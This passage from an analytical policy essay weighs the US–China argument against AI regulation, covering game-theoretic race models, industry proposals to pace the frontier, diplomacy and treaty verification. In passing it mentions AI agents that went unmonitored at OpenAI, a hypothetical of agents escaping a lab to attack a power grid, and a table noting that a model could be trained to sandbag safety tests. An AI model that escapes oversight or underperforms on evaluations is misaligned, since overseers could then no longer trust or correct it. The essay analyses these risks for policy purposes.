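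Competition with China also depends on talent. As of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their first degree in China, according to a study that Abiri cites, and many of them worked in the United States. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. If a few dozen excellent researchers stay in Beijing because of the fee, that could plausibly hurt America more than a duty to publish safety plans would.

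Copying can reduce a lead without any research. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Moonshot says that K3's progress came from its own technical inventions. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's claim, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defenses. That is some evidence, but Moonshot could have kept answers it had collected earlier, and K3.1 Pro built on a model that predates the stronger defenses.

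Outright theft would be worse, because a spy who copied the weights of an unreleased American model would erase a lead of several months in an afternoon. Warner's bill would let its board set enforceable security controls, which could protect that lead. Opponents of the bill who care mainly about China ought to support that part.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has written the most detailed attack on the China argument. "Mutually Assured Deregulation" (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of speed does more for national security than removing any danger through oversight would. A government that holds this belief plans to win first and write the rules later. Abiri thinks this plan makes sense only if the lead would last, rules would seriously slow development, and winning would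 improve security on balance, and that none of these conditions holds.

Abiri's main evidence against a durable lead is a popular website, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The top American model's advantage there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those numbers are out of date, but the explanations for them are still relevant. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. Developers published the weights of about two thirds of the major models released in 2023. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. DeepSeek reportedly trained its model for $6 million, while American rivals had spent about $100 million, although the smaller figure leaves out most of DeepSeek's development costs.

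On the second point, Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation. On the third, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, could later spread the ability to make biological weapons, and in the long run could lead rival countries to build systems that none of them can control. Each government uses the other's lack of rules to justify its own, and both end up less safe.

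The article's best point is about what happens after a lead runs out. Suppose an American company develops a dangerous ability four months before anyone in China. America has sole use of it for four months, then must live with rivals who also have it for as long as it remains dangerous. The rivals probably get it sooner than they otherwise would have, because imitation is easier than invention and the American company has shown that it can be done.

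But Abiri treats matching an American model as if it were catching up with the United States. Chinese developers have matched one American model after another within months, but each time American companies had already moved ahead. A country that keeps renewing its lead can stay ahead even if no single advantage lasts. Epoch AI's figures, which show American models in front for three years running, fit this description better than they fit Abiri's.

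Some of the benchmark evidence is also weaker than it looks. The gap on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. By then the best models of both countries were close to the highest score anyone could expect, so the test could barely distinguish them. Abiri also doubts that export controls can preserve a lead, but the delays reported at Z.ai and Moonshot are evidence against this view.

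Much of the evidence that rules speed up innovation compares fast regulation with slow regulation. British financial companies that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" got authorization 40% faster than companies that used the standard process. American drug review times fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms. These are good arguments for well-run agencies, but neither shows that a company moves faster with a regulator than without one. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri uses Baidu's six-month wait to show that China has rules, but the wait also shows that rules can cause delay.

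Finally, Abiri argues against an extreme view. Few people would say that a month of speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Cruz, for example, was negotiating a bill on biological and nuclear threats while he warned about China. A moderate opponent can accept most of Abiri's article and still think that a particular licensing scheme would use up too much of a lead that is only a few months long.

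### Could a short lead be decisive?

Abiri's argument works only if a few months don't matter much, and the best reply is that they might. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI will eventually help build better AI, so a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

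Suppose two countries progress at the same speed and one is four months ahead. At some level of ability, AI begins to do so much of the research that progress becomes five times as fast. The leader reaches that level first and makes 20 months of normal progress in the four months before its rival gets there. The rival then speeds up too and is still four months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability is now five times as large. In a war or a crisis, 20 months of progress could determine whether a defense works.

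On these assumptions, a delay of 45 days in reaching the faster stage would mean losing more than seven months of normal progress. This is a serious objection to rules that slow research inside a company, such as requiring a license to begin training. It is a much weaker objection to a review before release, because the company can use the new model in its own research while it waits. The race in this scenario is in internal research, but most of the bills before Congress deal mainly with what companies release.

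Nobody knows whether progress will speed up like this, and a shortage of chips could limit the leader's experiments however clever its AI became. This scenario also depends on the rival being unable to steal the model that gives the leader its advantage. If the rival can steal it, that advantage may last only until the first successful theft, and security rules become more valuable than speed.

It also assumes that the leader controls the AI doing the research. For about eleven days in July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. At five times the normal speed, a company could make almost two months of progress in that time, under the influence of systems it wasn't watching properly. A country gains nothing from a four-month lead if its AI doesn't do what the country wants. So fast research makes the fourth premise harder to judge, because it increases both the value of leading and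 the danger of leading carelessly.

Aschenbrenner saw this and wanted a long lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead can take several months to make sure a system is safe, while a country two months ahead may feel that it can't stop at all. On this view, a government should lengthen the lead by other means, such as chip controls and better security, and use some of the extra time for testing. If the insiders are right that the November chip rule will set Moonshot back by six months, a 45-day review would use up a quarter of the time America gained.

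## Can competing countries and companies restrain themselves together?

Someone who opposes American safety rules because China would gain from them may not object to rules that bind both countries. The argument from international competition therefore supports different policies depending on whether each side would slow down if it were sure the other would too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model for each case.

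### Two kinds of race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The tables below use invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

The better-known model is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

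The other model is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers restraint if B restrains, and racing only if B races. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 5*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. Two countries that would both like to slow down can end up racing because neither trusts the other.

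Reliable inspections may be enough to stop the race in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if somebody punishes cheating. With these numbers, any penalty for racing greater than 2 would make restraint the better choice. If the game is repeated, the two sides can also punish each other, because a country that cheats today can expect its rival to race from then on. That threat can keep both countries restrained if each thinks there is at least a 50% chance of another round after every round. The threat fails if a single round of cheating could produce a decisive lead.

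The danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that racing carries a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *q* is above 40%. A government that puts the risk at 50% is therefore in a stag hunt, while one that puts it at 1% is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it fully trusts the other to restrain itself.

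A country may also have reason to slow down alone. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, a 2023 newsletter, argued that reckless AI development might throw American society into chaos while China stayed stable, so competition with China was a reason for caution. That would make restraint the best choice whatever China did. The argument is plausible for harm that a country's own AI does at home, such as sudden unemployment, but weak for harm that a rival's AI could do from abroad.

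It is hard to tell which game describes competition in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because any company that slows down alone risks defeat, but that is also true in a stag hunt. The games differ in what a company would do after its rivals had verifiably slowed down, and nobody has yet seen such a slowdown.

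Public statements are weak evidence that a company would slow down if its rivals did, since a company that plans to race also benefits from persuading others to slow down. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. For example, a government in a stag hunt should be willing to accept inspections of its own AI data centers in exchange for inspections of its rival's, but neither the US nor China has publicly offered this. If one company paused and its rivals did too, that would also suggest a stag hunt. If the rivals used the time to get ahead, they might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they might doubt that the pause was real.

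### "Racing to the Precipice"

The tables show restraint as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

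Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/2, and winning is worth *s*, so it gains *s*ε/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2. Whenever *s* is below 1, the loss is larger than the gain, and each team does better by being more careful. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its choice, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

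Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, so its safety level falls to half its capability, and the overall risk of disaster rises to one in three.

If the teams also learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 5/12, or about 42%, because the leader now matches its safety level to its lead. If a team with a lead of 0.3 chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2 and still have some chance of success. If the leader chose 0.3, the other team could overtake it only by abandoning safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. So the leader chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore take hardly any precautions.

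The table gives the risk of disaster for several versions of the race, according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A lower µ raises the risk because cutting corners then does more to decide who wins. Less enmity lowers the risk, which favors joint projects and shared discoveries. Having more teams usually raises it. The situation of AI companies today is closest to the one in the last column, since testing firms publish rankings of the companies' models almost every week.

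These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the first AI matters, that each additional unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and that a team that causes a disaster suffers no more than its rivals do. They also depend on the teams choosing only once, with no law or agreement to restrain them. The first assumption looks doubtful at present, because several companies have models of similar ability and none has gained a permanent advantage.

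"To Regulate or Not", a later paper by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts (2020), instead assumes that a careless team puts its own progress at risk. Teams in its model choose repeatedly between careful development and careless development, which is faster but can cause a setback that makes the team lose its progress. They also copy whatever has worked for others. If the risk of a setback is high, teams become careful without any rule, and if it is low, haste does little harm and may benefit everyone. Rules are useful at intermediate levels of risk, where carelessness wins the race but leaves society worse off. Han and colleagues also found that the right policy depends on how soon a team could win, and that in a long race a regulator might do better to encourage risk-taking.

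OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 were setbacks of this kind, though other companies also bore some of the damage that its agents did.

### Why a company might want a binding rule

In a 1973 article, the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem among ice hockey players. Most of them didn't wear helmets, partly because a helmet slightly narrowed a player's vision, yet many would have voted for a rule that made everyone wear one. The rule would have put no one at a disadvantage, since their opponents would have had to wear helmets too.

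In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

Amodei (2026) set out a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could now greatly reduce the risk. Under the plan, every frontier company would first let in outside evaluators, who could confirm that it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then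 agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step needs a government's help, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. A statute would remove that risk. It would also stop any company from quietly leaving the agreement, so it would help in both of the games above.

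Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead, and companies that are behind have reason to ask for different terms. This is a good argument against letting the leading company write the rules, but a weaker one against Amodei's first step, which he wants governments to require of every frontier company.

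A binding rule works badly if it leaves out serious competitors, as a six-month pause for American developers alone would. But governments have sometimes found ways to put pressure on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Staying out became expensive, and eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty. The countries that make the best chips and chipmaking machines could apply similar pressure by selling them only to countries that accepted rules on AI. That would work until an outsider could make good enough chips itself, and the threat of being cut off gives China another reason to try.

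### A cap on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is about as hard for the model as choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did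 not propose a number for that limit, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on perplexity: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily manipulate it, and a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning. This is the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts to write code or solve problems, and perplexity measures only the first stage.

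Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under the cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 50% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75%). If the same were true of the best closed models, which have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a cap would slow them to about 7 points a year. The cap would probably slow progress less than this, because companies would move their money and best researchers to the second stage.

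Navies did much the same after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the great powers competed by building cruisers, many of them just under the treaty's size limit. A second treaty had to limit cruisers in 1930. The first treaty still ended an expensive contest in battleships for more than a decade, so a limit can be worth having even if countries find ways around it.

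Publishing scores has its own drawback. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes closely matched teams less careful. Those teams have no agreement to enforce, though, and companies that accept a limit need to know that their rivals are obeying it. An independent body could address both concerns by measuring every model in private and announcing only whether it was under the limit.

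### Paris and the United Nations

Governments have agreed on much less than the companies have proposed. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The Call therefore does little to answer the argument from competition, because the signers have no matching promise from these competitors.

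Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN in December 1953, and it came into existence in July 1957. Its inspectors gained their main task only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries could probably agree within a year on how to report incidents, which would require little of them, but it would be remarkable if they agreed on inspections that quickly.

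### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China talked about AI several times in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. The last round was in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

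The new talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The summit also extended the trade truce by only two months, which is a weak basis for any long-term agreement.

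On November 11, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of a new round of AI dialogue between the United States and China, and had said the two governments were building direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026).

Such a channel could be valuable even if both countries keep racing. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation without requiring either side to slow its research. But the channel only helps if both sides are willing to talk, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

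MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest dialogue in which experts exchange technical methods for dealing with shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. The two governments would leave out export controls and avoid anything like an arms-control treaty. This is a sensible way to keep the talks going, but it can't settle whether either country would accept limits if the other did, and the argument from competition depends on that.

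### What could inspectors check?

Any limit on development needs a way to detect cheating, and large data centers are the easiest thing to monitor. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100 chip, a training run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 320,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellite images can show buildings, power lines and cooling systems on that scale. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need a tenth as much power and would be far easier to hide. Better chips and methods will reduce the power needed in both cases.

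| Target of a limit | How inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | Use many small sites or rent chips abroad |
| Advanced chips | Factory records, random counts | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
| Large training runs | Computer logs, saved copies of the unfinished model | Split up the run or disguise it as work for customers |
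| Dangerous abilities | Tests by outsiders | Hide the best model or train it to do badly in tests |
| Better training methods | Hardly at all | Keep the research secret |
| Copies of a finished model | Hardly at all | Carry the weights away on a portable drive |

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. This only works for chips on the register, so inspectors would also need records from the factories. Those records would be easier to collect because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

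Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In a 2023 paper, "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors an account of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few short sections to see whether the results matched. They would need secure chips and some access to information that companies and armies guard closely. Neither country is likely to let the other's officials look inside its best models, so a treaty would need neutral inspectors or equipment that both sides trusted.

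### When some countries cheat

Arms control does not require perfect inspection. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to detect underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could watch the others from a distance. An AI treaty could likewise cover very large training runs and leave out research methods, which no one can monitor.

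The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how joint restraint can fail. It banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Inspections can be difficult because laboratories that make vaccines can look much like laboratories that make weapons. AI may pose the same problem, since a data center that trains a dangerous model may look just like one that serves customers.

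An international agreement can make the world much safer even if some countries break it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American promises to defend allies also helped.

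How much cheating a treaty can tolerate depends on what a cheat can gain before anyone notices. A few hidden warheads made little difference to countries that each had thousands. With AI, one hidden training run might matter a great deal, so a cap would have to sit below the level that governments feared. If inspectors needed three months to discover a violation, a cheat progressing at the recent rate would gain about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index, and the cap would need at least that much margin. If AI made research five times as fast, the margin would have to be at least 17.5 points, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate.
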